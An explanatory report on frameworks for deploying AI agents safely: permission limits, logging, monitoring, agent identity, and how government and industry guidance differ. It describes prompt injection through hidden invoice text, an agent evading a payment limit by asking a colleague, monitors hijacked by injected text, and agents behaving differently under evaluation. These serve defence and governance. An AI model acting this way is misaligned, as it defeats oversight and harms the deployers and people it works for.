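# Frameworks for deploying AI agents safely: visibility, risk limits and staged trust

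## What AI agents are and why their deployers need to see what they do

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that plans over several steps and acts through software tools with limited human supervision. The model itself only produces text, which the agent uses to take actions such as searching a database, sending an email, changing a file or paying a bill. The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. AI companies, academics and standards bodies have published frameworks for deploying agents safely since 2023, and governments added substantial guidance in 2026. The recurring measures are limits on access, records of activity, live monitoring, human approval, gradual increases in autonomy and a way to stop the agent.

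### The parts of an agent

A manufacturer might use an agent to handle invoices from its suppliers. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads it, finds the matching purchase order, checks that the goods arrived, enters the amount in the accounts ledger and prepares a payment. If the price on the invoice differs from the price on the order, it writes to the supplier to ask why.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the components of such a system. The model is the language model that interprets the invoice and selects the next step. Instructions set out the model's role and limits in ordinary language, for instance that it must never pay an invoice without a purchase order. Memory holds information between steps or sessions, such as a supplier's usual terms. Planning is the model's ability to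 produce a series of steps for a task. Tools connect the model to other systems, here the mailbox, the purchasing database, the ledger and the bank, and each request to a tool is a tool call. The framework also includes protocols, which are the common formats in which agents exchange messages with tools and with each other, and two safety components: controls, and logging and monitoring.

An instruction not to make payments above €5,000 works only if the model follows it, whereas a control, such as a bank connection that rejects those payments, works regardless of what the model produces. IMDA draws this distinction in its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent. It tells deployers to enforce human approval in the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt.

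### Action space and autonomy

How much an agent can do depends on its action space and its autonomy. Its action space is the set of actions its deployer permits, which depends on its tools and the permissions on them. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself when and how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. IMDA, which takes the distinction between action space and autonomy from the World Economic Forum, describes four degrees of human involvement. A person may approve every action, work alongside the agent and approve significant steps, approve only critical steps such as a payment above a set amount, or observe and audit afterwards.

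An agent's action space and its autonomy can vary separately. An invoice agent that can only read the mailbox and the ledger has a small action space, but its deployer can still let it decide how to investigate discrepancies. An agent with access to the bank has a large action space but little autonomy if it must follow a fixed procedure and wait for a clerk to approve each payment.

IMDA treats risk as depending on impact (how bad the harm would be) and likelihood (how probable it is), and sorts the features of a deployment by which of the two they affect. The main features apply to the invoice agent as follows.

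| Feature | What it raises | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Suppliers' bank details and prices can leak, more so if memory keeps them between sessions |
| Permission to change data | Impact | An agent that can only read the ledger cannot corrupt it |
| Irreversible actions | Impact | A clerk can correct a ledger entry, but may never recover a payment to a fraudster |
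| Autonomy | Likelihood | A fixed procedure leaves fewer chances to choose a wrong step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Matching one invoice to one order is easier than judging a disputed part-delivery |
| Access to external systems | Both | Outside emails can carry attacks, and the agent's own messages can carry data out |

Removing the agent's permission to pay limits the harm its mistakes can do, although it doesn't make the agent more accurate. A deployer can make this change without knowing how often the agent makes mistakes, so restricting the actions an agent can take is attractive when the agent is new and nobody has reliable error rates for it yet.

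Dayos, an automation firm based in Singapore, works this way, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. It scored each type of internal IT request on how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be and how feasible human review was. Its agent now handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer signs off. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and production deployments. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs. The case study gives no error rate for any tier, so it does not show how well the scoring separated safe tickets from dangerous ones.

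### How agents go wrong

The most obvious way an agent can fail is by making a mistake, such as misreading an amount, calling the wrong tool, or calling the right tool with the wrong input. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues observed that rare failures compound when a task requires a long sequence of correct actions. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors at different steps are independent, it gets *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, an agent that processes each invoice in ten steps makes a mistake on roughly one invoice in ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). Real errors are not independent, and agents sometimes catch their own, so this calculation illustrates how reliability falls as tasks get longer but does not predict actual error rates.

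An agent can also exceed its authority. It might simply skip an approval that company policy requires. Shavit and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which the agent gets someone else to carry out a forbidden action. For example, if the invoice agent can send email but isn't allowed to release a large payment, it could email a colleague in the treasury department and ask them to release the money. A list of forbidden tool calls would not catch this. Shavit and colleagues suggest limiting the agent's contact with the outside world to channels that the deployer monitors.

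Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in material an agent will read, to make it follow their instructions instead of the deployer's. For example, a fraudster might email an invoice with a line in white type on a white background saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should update the record and pay today. The model receives both its instructions and the invoice as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts it should obey. If it follows the hidden line, it uses its own tools and permissions, so the ledger shows an ordinary change of details followed by an ordinary payment. IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which the deployer maps every route that untrusted data can take through the system, such as the route from the email attachment to the bank in this example.

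Failures can also spread. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain in which one invented inventory figure causes later steps to order far too much or too little stock. When several agents share memory and intermediate results, the error spreads further, and sensitive data can spread too. Agents in different organisations can also fail together if they run on the same model. Shavit and colleagues imagine a lender that employs just enough staff to handle the 1% of cases in which its loan-approval chatbot fails. If a fault hits every chatbot at once, lending stops. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point to the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading algorithms entered a destabilising feedback loop. They add that an agent may start other agents, so anyone who stops the first must also find and stop the others.

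All of this describes what can happen, and IMDA does not say how often the risks it lists occur. The two papers were written when agents still struggled with some simple tasks, as Chan and colleagues acknowledged.

### Why a deployer needs to see

Employers have long faced a version of this problem, which economists call the principal-agent problem. The person who delegates a task knows less about how it is being done than the person doing it. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual remedies work poorly on AI agents. A bonus or the threat of dismissal can motivate a bookkeeper, but an AI agent does not by default value money or freedom. Human supervisors struggle to keep up with the speed and scale at which agents operate, and too much supervision defeats the purpose of using them. Kolt sees one advantage over human staff in that developers can design agents to record their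 activities automatically.

Deployers still need to monitor an agent that was tested before launch. Chan and colleagues note that such tests don't cover changes that users and deployers make later, such as connecting the agent to new tools, retraining the model on their own data or giving it different prompts. For example, the invoice agent that passed its tests in March may have access to a second bank account by June.

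### OpenAI's seven practices

Shavit and colleagues wanted to establish who should do what. They distinguish the model developer, the system deployer and the user, and propose a baseline of good conduct for each, so that after an accident one can identify who fell short of it. Their illustration is a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have built a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have withheld the authority to buy, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each can blame the others. The authors therefore hold that at least one person or company must be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. They offer seven practices:

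1. Evaluating suitability for the task. The deployer or the user tests the agent on each subtask and then from end to end, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
2. Constraining the action space and requiring approval. The deployer blocks some actions entirely and makes others wait for a person. It can also have the agent "time out" until someone reauthorises it.
3. Setting default behaviours. The developer shapes the model to prefer the least disruptive course and to ask when the user's goal is unclear.
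4. Legibility of agent activity. The deployer shows the user the agent's reasoning and a ledger of its actions. The authors caution that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.
5. Automatic monitoring. A second AI system reviews the reasoning and actions of the first. Using the same model for both may double the running cost, and an injected text that hijacks the agent may also hijack the monitor that reads it, in which case nobody learns of the attack.
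6. Attributability. Each running agent carries an identifier that leads back to an accountable person. The authors would keep this optional in many circumstances, while letting third parties demand it for high-stakes dealings.
7. Interruptibility. The user can always shut the agent down, along with any agents it has started, and the agent prepares a fallback for work it leaves half done.

Legibility, monitoring and attributability are all ways of seeing what an agent does. Interruption depends on them, since someone has to notice a problem before stopping it. The paper describes its list of practices as initial and says it could not fully mitigate the risks of even 2023's systems. It also leaves out the cybersecurity of agents, including ways to stop an attacker from hijacking one. For the manufacturer with the doctored invoice, the seven practices offer several ways to contain or detect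 the false payment but no specific defence against the injection itself.

### Three measures for visibility

A month later, in January 2024, Chan and colleagues called this idea visibility. They define it as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how, and propose three kinds of measures for obtaining it.

An agent identifier shows other parties that an agent is involved in an interaction, or which one. It may come with an "agent card" describing the underlying model, the particular agent and the people responsible for it. Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens so that the deployer or a tool provider can flag or block it. It is suited to catching breaches of clear rules, such as a spending cap, and requires no stored record. Activity logs record selected inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct events later. With the doctored invoice, the bank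 could see from the identifier whose agent had ordered the payment, monitoring might hold the payment because the account is new, and an investigator could use the log to trace the payment back to the email.

Chan and colleagues want visibility for a wider audience than OpenAI's paper does, where legibility mainly serves the user. They want tool providers and the other parties to a transaction to see identifiers, regulators to trace a harmful agent to its operator, researchers to study logs, and the public to have at least summary statistics. They use "deployer" to mean the firm that runs an agent and serves it to customers, and that firm can see the agent's inputs and outputs by default. If a manufacturer rents its invoice agent from a software vendor, the vendor is the deployer and the manufacturer is a user, which sees only what its contract and the product allow.

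Some people will run agents on downloaded models without going through such a firm. For these cases, Chan and colleagues suggest relying on cloud computing companies, which can spot very large deployments, and on tool providers, which could refuse access to agents without identifiers.

The paper warns that monitoring agents could threaten privacy and concentrate power. If agents act for people in most areas of life, information about agents amounts to information about their users, and a government or a deployer could exploit it for surveillance. The paper proposes giving each party only the detail and records it needs, and releasing identifiable records only on a showing of compelling need, after a third party's approval, or both. Power could become concentrated because a handful of companies dominates cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of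 society. If banks and shops admitted only agents from certified firms, people would have to use those firms however intrusive their logging. The paper argues that voluntary standards, free open-source identifiers and a focus on high-risk tools and business use would reduce this risk. Shavit and colleagues had raised a similar concern that monitoring could become a tool of central control, especially for authoritarian governments.

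Chan and colleagues presented a range of options and asked for further research into their feasibility and side effects, rather than calling for immediate adoption.

### Four grades of evidence

Whether any of these measures reduces harm is an empirical question. Support for them comes in four grades, from most to least direct.

- *Controlled measurement on agents.* Researchers run agents on the same tasks with and without a measure and compare the results. For the invoice agent, they might plant hidden instructions in 50 of 1,000 test invoices and count the diverted payments under each condition.
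- *Observation of deployed agents or incidents.* Someone records what happens in real use, for example how often clerks reject a payment the agent proposes. The setting is real, but there is usually no comparison group.
- *Inference from other fields.* A measure worked for drugs, aircraft or bank staff, and may work for agents.
- *Expert judgement alone.* Informed people think the measure sensible and give reasons.

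The seven practices and the three visibility measures rest mostly on expert judgement, with some inference from other fields. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) shows the value and limits of such inference. It reports that monitoring and investigation by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries, and that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow. Reports about agents probably need follow-up too, but the benefit may differ in size, and the paper leaves the effectiveness of different kinds of AI monitoring to future work.

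Repeating a recommendation does not strengthen the evidence for it. Kolt recommends improving visibility through identifiers, real-time surveillance and logging, citing a paper he co-wrote with Chan and colleagues. His summary adds no new test and omits that paper's call for caution about immediate adoption. Stein and colleagues also urge governments to support agent identifiers, but Chan and colleagues thank both Stein and Shavit for comments on their draft. These papers are therefore not independent support for the recommendation. Government frameworks borrow in the same way, as IMDA acknowledges in its footnotes.

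Wide agreement still has some value. IMDA revised its framework after feedback from more than 60 companies, and advice that remains after such feedback is probably workable. But finding out how much harm a recommended measure prevents requires comparing agents that have it with agents that don't.

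## The main frameworks and where they differ

By late 2026, a company preparing to deploy an agent could consult at least eight sets of published advice. They came from a group of cyber security agencies, Singapore's IMDA, a US standards institute, the World Economic Forum, a university, a security non-profit and two AI developers. None is legally binding. They recommend many of the same measures but differ on how much risk a deployer should accept, whether agents are mainly a security problem or an accountability problem, and how much of the problem is new.

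### Who issued the advice

The most restrictive advice comes from the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of their cyber security agencies co-wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. They wrote it for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, to protect national security and infrastructure from attacks on agents and from agents' own misbehaviour. They sort the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread between connected parts, and unclear accountability. They then make dozens of recommendations for developers, vendors and operators. They illustrate the risks with hypothetical scenarios, but give no figures on how often such failures happen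 or how much the recommended measures reduce them.

Singapore's framework has a more commercial purpose. It aims to help organisations manage the risks well enough to adopt agents with confidence. The country's minister for digital development launched version 1.0 at Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for enterprises. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, and IMDA updated it on 5 June. Version 1.5 adds the risks of systems in which several agents interact, advice on choosing between types of control, procedures for reviewing changes to a running system, and case studies from companies, including the one from Dayos. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

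The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. It started a programme in February 2026 to develop standards for agents and has not yet issued a full set of recommendations for deployers. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the programme supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Its stated goals include public trust in agents and US dominance in AI. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page (2026) describes any future guidelines as voluntary.

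A related NIST project on agent identity has moved faster. Its concept paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The concept paper led to ten design tenets, published in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). The project's current title refers to "SI agents" because an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The term does not indicate how capable the agents are.

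The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) is a playbook for practitioners who are testing or deploying agents. The Forum wrote it with Capgemini, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Its central proposal is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a document that records, for each deployment, what the agent may do, in which workflow and under which controls, who is accountable for it, and when the authorisation is due for renewal. The advice draws on working group meetings, workshops and interviews. The Forum describes the ACAP as an early contribution that will need revision.

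In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a risk-management profile for agents. It adapts NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework, which predates the current wave of agents. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. It lists threats such as attackers redirecting an agent's goals or misusing its tools.

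Google and Anthropic published principles for AI agents in 2025. Under the three principles in Google's paper on agent security, an agent should have clearly identified human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. Anthropic's framework covers human control, transparency, alignment with users' expectations, privacy and security. Both companies sell agents, and their principles mainly concern how they build their own products.

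| Issuer and date | Type of text | Audience | Main aim | Basis for the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Government guidance | Governments, critical infrastructure, industry | Protect systems from compromised or misbehaving agents | Agencies' expertise |
| IMDA, January and May 2026 | Government model framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Confident adoption, with people accountable | Company feedback and case studies |
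| NIST, from February 2026 | Standards programme | Industry and standards bodies | Secure agents that work together; US leadership | Public comments and research |
| World Economic Forum, May 2026 | Business playbook | Practitioners | A clear authorisation for each deployment | Working groups, workshops, interviews |
| UC Berkeley, 2026 | Academic risk profile | Developers and deployers | Extend NIST's risk framework to agents | NIST's framework and research |
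| OWASP, December 2025 | Threat list | Security and software teams | Identify the main threats | Practitioners' judgement |
| Google, 2025 | Company principles | Developers and security teams | Limit what a hijacked or mistaken agent can do | Company's own experience |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Company principles | Developers and users | Keep useful agents under human control | Company's own experience |

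Voluntary standards can still become requirements in practice. The law firm Pillsbury suggested in early 2026 that institutions comment on NIST's work before the resulting standards influence procurement requirements and supervisory action. If a bank or a government department wrote such a standard into its contracts, suppliers would have to meet it to win the business. The record-keeping duties in the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, are legally binding for the systems they cover.

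### How much risk to accept

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest that organisations consider simplifying or abolishing a repetitive task before giving it to an agent. IMDA instead asks deployers to weigh the risks against the benefits, limit what the agent can do, and then decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is tolerable. It sets no threshold, noting only that some uses, such as financial transactions, have less room for error than others.

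A payroll agent in one of IMDA's case studies shows how much these positions differ. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses the agent to run its monthly payroll, which includes calculating salaries, checking expense claims and paying staff. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total transfer. A secure hardware environment holds the salary figures and bank details, so the agent works with reference codes instead. The environment also blocks any action outside the director's limits. A deployer following IMDA could conclude that these measures make the remaining risk tolerable, but one following the Five Eyes agencies would struggle to describe payroll as low-risk and non-sensitive, even with good controls.

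A fixed ceiling, like a withheld permission, does not depend on reliable error rates. Weighing risks requires an estimate of how likely they are, and the agencies doubt that current tests can provide one. They point out that test results can change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. If a deployer can do little better than guess at the likelihood, it cannot reliably judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

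A ceiling based on the task, however, applies regardless of the agent's role in it. Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on the sources of its clients' wealth. The agents read tax submissions, property documents and other sensitive material, but they have no authority to make decisions. Designated staff validate and approve the memos. A ban on using agents for sensitive tasks would prohibit this arrangement as well as one in which the agent accepts or rejects clients by itself. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, prefers governance based on risk and context. Its members have an interest in avoiding blanket limits, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

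The Five Eyes ceiling is also not absolute. The agencies acknowledge that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. For high-stakes actions, they recommend requiring both agreement among several agents and a person's approval, and they advise widening access in phases. They conclude that caution is needed until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, but they do not specify how an organisation would know when that had happened. IMDA is strict about immature products, and advises against using OpenClaw, as supplied, in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions.

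The agencies and the World Economic Forum use different criteria for choosing tasks. The agencies say agents can automate repetitive, well-defined, low-risk work. The Forum recommends an agent when people can describe the goal and constraints but cannot specify every step in advance, and it regards a fully scripted workflow as ordinary automation. Many of the tasks the agencies consider safest may therefore not need an agent. An agent is better suited to work whose steps are hard to predict and whose mistakes do little harm. For the manufacturer in the earlier example, a conventional program could match routine invoices to orders. An agent would be more useful for investigating a price discrepancy and drafting an email for a clerk to send, but releasing the payment would not be low-risk.

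### Security and accountability

The Five Eyes agencies treat an agent mainly as something an attacker could exploit. In one of their scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. In the logs, these actions look like a trusted agent's normal work, which delays detection. Narrower permissions, stronger credentials and better monitoring would all help.

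The World Economic Forum sees the main difficulty as organisational. In its working group's experience, companies understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be allowed to do in a particular workflow. The Forum wants every deployment to have named owners for five decisions: defining the agent's role, granting or expanding its authority, accepting the risk, supervising actions with serious consequences, and approving major changes. An agent has no clear legal status, moral responsibility or reputation to protect, so the organisation has to assign responsibility to people.

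IMDA gives similar weight to responsibility, and one of its case studies shows how duties can be divided. PwC Singapore uses three coordinated agents to draft sections of internal reports. A use case owner confirms that the task is appropriate and remains accountable for responsible use. The technology risk team advises on controls, and the development team maintains the system and its safeguards. The staff who use a draft must check it for accuracy and approve it. If a false figure reached a final report, PwC could ask whether the developers had chosen poor sources or the reviewer had failed to check them.

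These approaches catch different failures. If the manufacturer's invoice agent consistently settled disputes with large suppliers first and left small firms waiting, a security team might see nothing wrong, because nobody had attacked the agent and it had stayed within its permissions. IMDA treats biased or unfair actions as one of five main types of harm and gives vendor selection as an example, while the Five Eyes agencies mention bias only briefly. IMDA is also concerned that staff will lose the skills to do the work themselves, which could leave a business unable to do it when its agent fails. However, naming an owner for the invoice agent would not stop a hidden instruction from diverting a payment.

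The texts also use "accountability" in different senses. The Five Eyes agencies treat it largely as a problem of tracing an outcome through many steps, agents and logs to the component that caused it. IMDA and the Forum treat it mainly as a question of who must answer for the outcome. A good log might show that the invoice agent took an old account number from its memory, but it would not settle whether the software vendor or the manufacturer should bear the loss. So IMDA tells deployers to clarify such obligations in their contracts.

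The agencies and IMDA differ in emphasis, since the agencies also want policies to define legal accountability and IMDA also recommends analysing possible attacks. But the emphasis affects who takes charge. A company that follows only the security advice may leave agents to its security department, which has no particular expertise in treating suppliers fairly. A company that concentrates on assigning responsibility may list everyone responsible for an agent but still leave it with access to every account.

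### Whether agents need new frameworks

Because agents run on computers, use networks and exchange data with other software, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to manage them within established cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. Organisations can then use methods they already know, including access management, continuous monitoring and incident response plans. IMDA agrees that the underlying risks are familiar, because agents inherit the weaknesses of conventional software and of language models.

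The agencies' scenarios give this view some support. Three of the five depend heavily on permissions that were too broad or out of date, and conventional access controls could have prevented or limited all three incidents. One is the procurement agent. In another, a customer support agent relies on old authorisation decisions after an attacker has compromised a scheduling component. In the third, an agent with broad access to company devices installs a security patch and also deletes the firewall logs, because an employee outside the privileged IT group asked it to do both.

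Existing business controls can also help. Fraudsters sent companies false bank details long before AI agents existed, and finance departments learned to phone the supplier on a known number before changing an account. That check works against a doctored invoice whether a clerk or an agent reads it.

NIST's work on identity also begins with existing standards. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*, the concept paper considers several, including OAuth, which lets one program use another service with limited permissions, and zero trust, in which systems verify requests instead of trusting anything already inside the network. Adapting these standards would save companies from running a separate security system for agents.

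Advocates of new frameworks argue that an agent can cause harm through actions it has permission to take. The agencies give the example of an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime. It might disable security updates because installing them requires a restart. An access control can allow or block the agent's changes to the update settings, but it cannot detect whether a particular change serves the owner's purpose. Removing the permission would prevent the problem but also stop the agent from managing updates.

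Testing is also less informative for agents than for most software, which usually gives the same result under the same conditions. The agencies note that an agent may act differently when given identical prompts, and that some models change their behaviour during evaluations. Deployers therefore need repeated trials, and even these may not show how an agent will behave in real use.

Some failures come from how components interact, even when each component appears to work. In another of the agencies' scenarios, agents that plan, retrieve information and carry out tasks keep passing ambiguous work to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some then produce false outputs that the others accept. Inspecting each agent separately might not expose the fault. The agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis. This established safety engineering method examines how the parts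 of a system control and affect one another, but many IT departments do not routinely use it.

IMDA notes that existing identity systems usually assume fixed permissions and a single user, whereas an agent may act for several people or create other agents. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST thinks identity frameworks must evolve to cover such agents. By October, NIST acknowledged that current standards and technology did not fully meet all ten of its tenets, according to Biometric Update.

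Google combines the two positions by recommending both conventional controls that enforce fixed limits and defences that use AI models to judge whether an action makes sense in context. The fixed limits still apply if an attacker deceives the model, and the model may detect harmful actions that no rule covers. The Five Eyes agencies take a similar position, listing conventional security measures as prerequisites for deploying agents but accepting that governance designed for people does not always work for autonomous systems.

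The disagreement is therefore about how much harm agents cause while acting within properly chosen permissions. If excessive access explains most incidents, organisations should focus on applying the controls they already have. If agents often misuse permissions they need, better access management will leave much of the problem unsolved. A count of real incidents by cause would help show which is true. The agencies' scenarios can't show this because the agencies wrote them to illustrate particular risks.

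The value of a new framework depends partly on what an organisation already does. A company that records an owner, purpose and expiry date for every automated account would gain less from the World Economic Forum's ACAP than one whose agents share a password.

### What developers disclose about safety

Deployers can follow much of this advice only if they know how their agents work. Many buy agents from other companies, so they depend on what those companies disclose. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public information on 30 prominent agents.

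The researchers began with 95 candidates and selected general-purpose agents that were publicly available, needed no software engineering skills, and could make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. Each agent also had to attract substantial public interest or come from a significant developer, for example one worth at least $1 billion. The final sample consisted of 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms, as they stood on 31 December 2025.

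The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, including its developer, technical design, autonomy and safety. They used documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved. A second researcher reviewed each entry. The companies then had four weeks to correct the results, but the researchers received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents.

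Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). Gaps were much more common in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty. In these fields, 66% of entries were empty for enterprise platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in one.

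Developers published little about their safety tests. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system cards, which describe a system's capabilities, risks and test results. The paper's case study of ChatGPT Agent gives the number of agents with system cards as two, apparently by mistake. Other developers often relied on documents about the underlying model. These may not cover what happens when a developer gives that model memory, tools and permission to act.

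Twenty agents had documented ways to pause or stop them, nine had documented isolation from other systems, and 18 had programmes for reporting security vulnerabilities. Users of 12 agents either could not monitor their usage or got a notice only when they reached a limit.

The index measures public disclosure, so an empty field does not prove that a safeguard is missing. A developer may test an agent thoroughly without publishing the results, or give enterprise customers confidential documents during contract negotiations. The index could therefore overstate the difference in actual safety between companies that publish a lot and those that do not. It also leaves out specialised agents and those that companies build solely for their own use.

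Even so, the high figure for enterprise platforms matters for deployers because developers of these platforms often leave customers to configure the safeguards. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for instance, require approval for actions by default, but customers can let automatically triggered agents work without it. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tested the platform's security, but does not publish the methods or results. Customers have to choose suitable limits but cannot inspect the underlying model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use the agents.

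Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting appears insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary. Their data support the first claim more directly than the second, because they show that many developers disclose little when disclosure is optional but include no comparison with developers who are legally required to disclose. The index predates the government frameworks of 2026, so it provides a baseline for measuring their influence but cannot show whether companies have followed them.

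### Whether deployers follow the advice

Less is known about deployers. A McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, cited by Staufer and colleagues, found that 62% were at least experimenting with agents. That figure doesn't show how many had limited the agents' permissions or assigned someone to supervise them. Similarly, IMDA reports how many companies commented on its framework, but that doesn't show how many apply it.

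The World Economic Forum reports qualitative evidence from its working group that organisations often lacked a consistent way to decide what an agent should be authorised to do. Some agents also bypass formal adoption because employees can create them with simple software and share them with colleagues. The Forum recommends bringing an agent under formal governance once it connects to company systems, operates across teams or takes actions with serious consequences, though a company would first have to discover that the agent exists.

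IMDA's case studies provide more detail, but they describe companies that chose to take part. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels according to factors such as their permissions and human oversight, and reviews agents at higher levels more strictly. By default, MSD also confines agents from outside vendors to those vendors' own platforms, because vendors may not have tested them across several systems. When IMDA published the case study, MSD was still building a system to enforce its policies while agents run, which it intended to have in place before allowing the highest levels of autonomy.

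IMDA recommends giving an agent only the minimum tools and data it needs, but another of its own case studies departs from this advice. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents around the clock and designed the system to access as much information as possible. It applies tighter limits to an agent that talks to outsiders, including a separate dataset and human vetting of incoming messages. The company values broad internal access because it helps the agents coordinate, for example by warning engineers that a planned upgrade would clash with a marketing campaign. But an attacker who compromised the internal system could reach far more data than any single task requires.

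## Agent identity and limits on access

Before a program acts on an agent's request, it has to establish who is making the request (authentication) and what that party may do (authorisation). Companies have managed both for staff and software for decades. Agents make this harder because a single agent may work for many people, choose how to pursue a goal and read text from strangers along the way.

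### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose Ana, an accounts clerk, asks the manufacturer's invoice agent to prepare a payment of €3,200 to a supplier. The agent sends a tool call to the ledger. A well-designed system then checks the agent's identity and credential, the authority Ana has delegated to it, the rule that covers the payment, and when the permission expires.

Each call to the ledger should identify the agent and whoever it is acting for. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says that an agent doing a job for the business should run under its own identity, with permissions that fit the job. Thakker says an agent doing a task for one person should also have its own identity, but each request should carry that person's identity as well. The invoice agent is working for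 the business when it sorts the morning's post, but it is working for Ana when she asks for this payment, so the ledger should record both her name and the agent's with the payment.

The agent proves its identity with a credential, often a token, which is a short piece of data from the company's identity service. The token can record who the agent is, who it is acting for, which system should accept it and what it permits. A bearer token works for anyone who holds it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, points to the Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession protocol, which ties a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. The post also names established standards that agent systems can build on, including OAuth 2.0 for limited permissions and SPIFFE, which gives each running program an identity that other programs can verify.

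Under Thakker's approach, when the agent works for Ana, it may do only what the company permits both of them to do. If *A* is the set of actions permitted to the agent and *U* is the set permitted to Ana, the agent's authority for this task is *A* ∩ *U*. For example, suppose the agent may draft payments of up to €5,000 to any supplier, while Ana may draft payments of up to €10,000 but only to suppliers in her region. When working for Ana, the agent may draft payments of up to €5,000 and only to suppliers in her region.

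The same rule applies when an agent delegates to another agent. If the invoice agent passes part of the job to a second agent with permissions *B*, the second agent's authority should be no more than *A* ∩ *B* ∩ *U*, so that authority can shrink along a chain of delegation but never grow. To enforce this, each system in the chain needs information about what the previous people and agents were allowed to do. NIST describes Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one way to carry that information along the chain.

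A separate program, the policy decision point, then applies the company's rules to the request. A rule might permit a draft payment if the amount is within the limit, a matching purchase order exists and the supplier's account is active. The program is ordinary software, so the same facts always produce the same answer, and persuasive text in an invoice has no effect on it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using a central policy decision point to check identity and authorisation for every request.

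Finally, the credential should expire soon after the agent finishes using it. If Ana's request takes two minutes, a token that lasts for five leaves little time for misuse. For actions with serious consequences, the agencies recommend just-in-time credentials, which the identity service issues only when the agent is about to act. They also want agents to supply fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call.

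### Shared accounts and old permissions

Many deployments omit some of these steps. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their own personal or work passwords. If Ana does this, the ledger records only her name. The agent can reach everything she can, including systems unrelated to invoices, and the manufacturer can no longer prove which payments she made herself. NIST considers this especially serious for financial transactions and health records, where an organisation may need to prove that a particular person authorised an action. The post draws on public comments and discussions with companies, and does not estimate how many share credentials this way.

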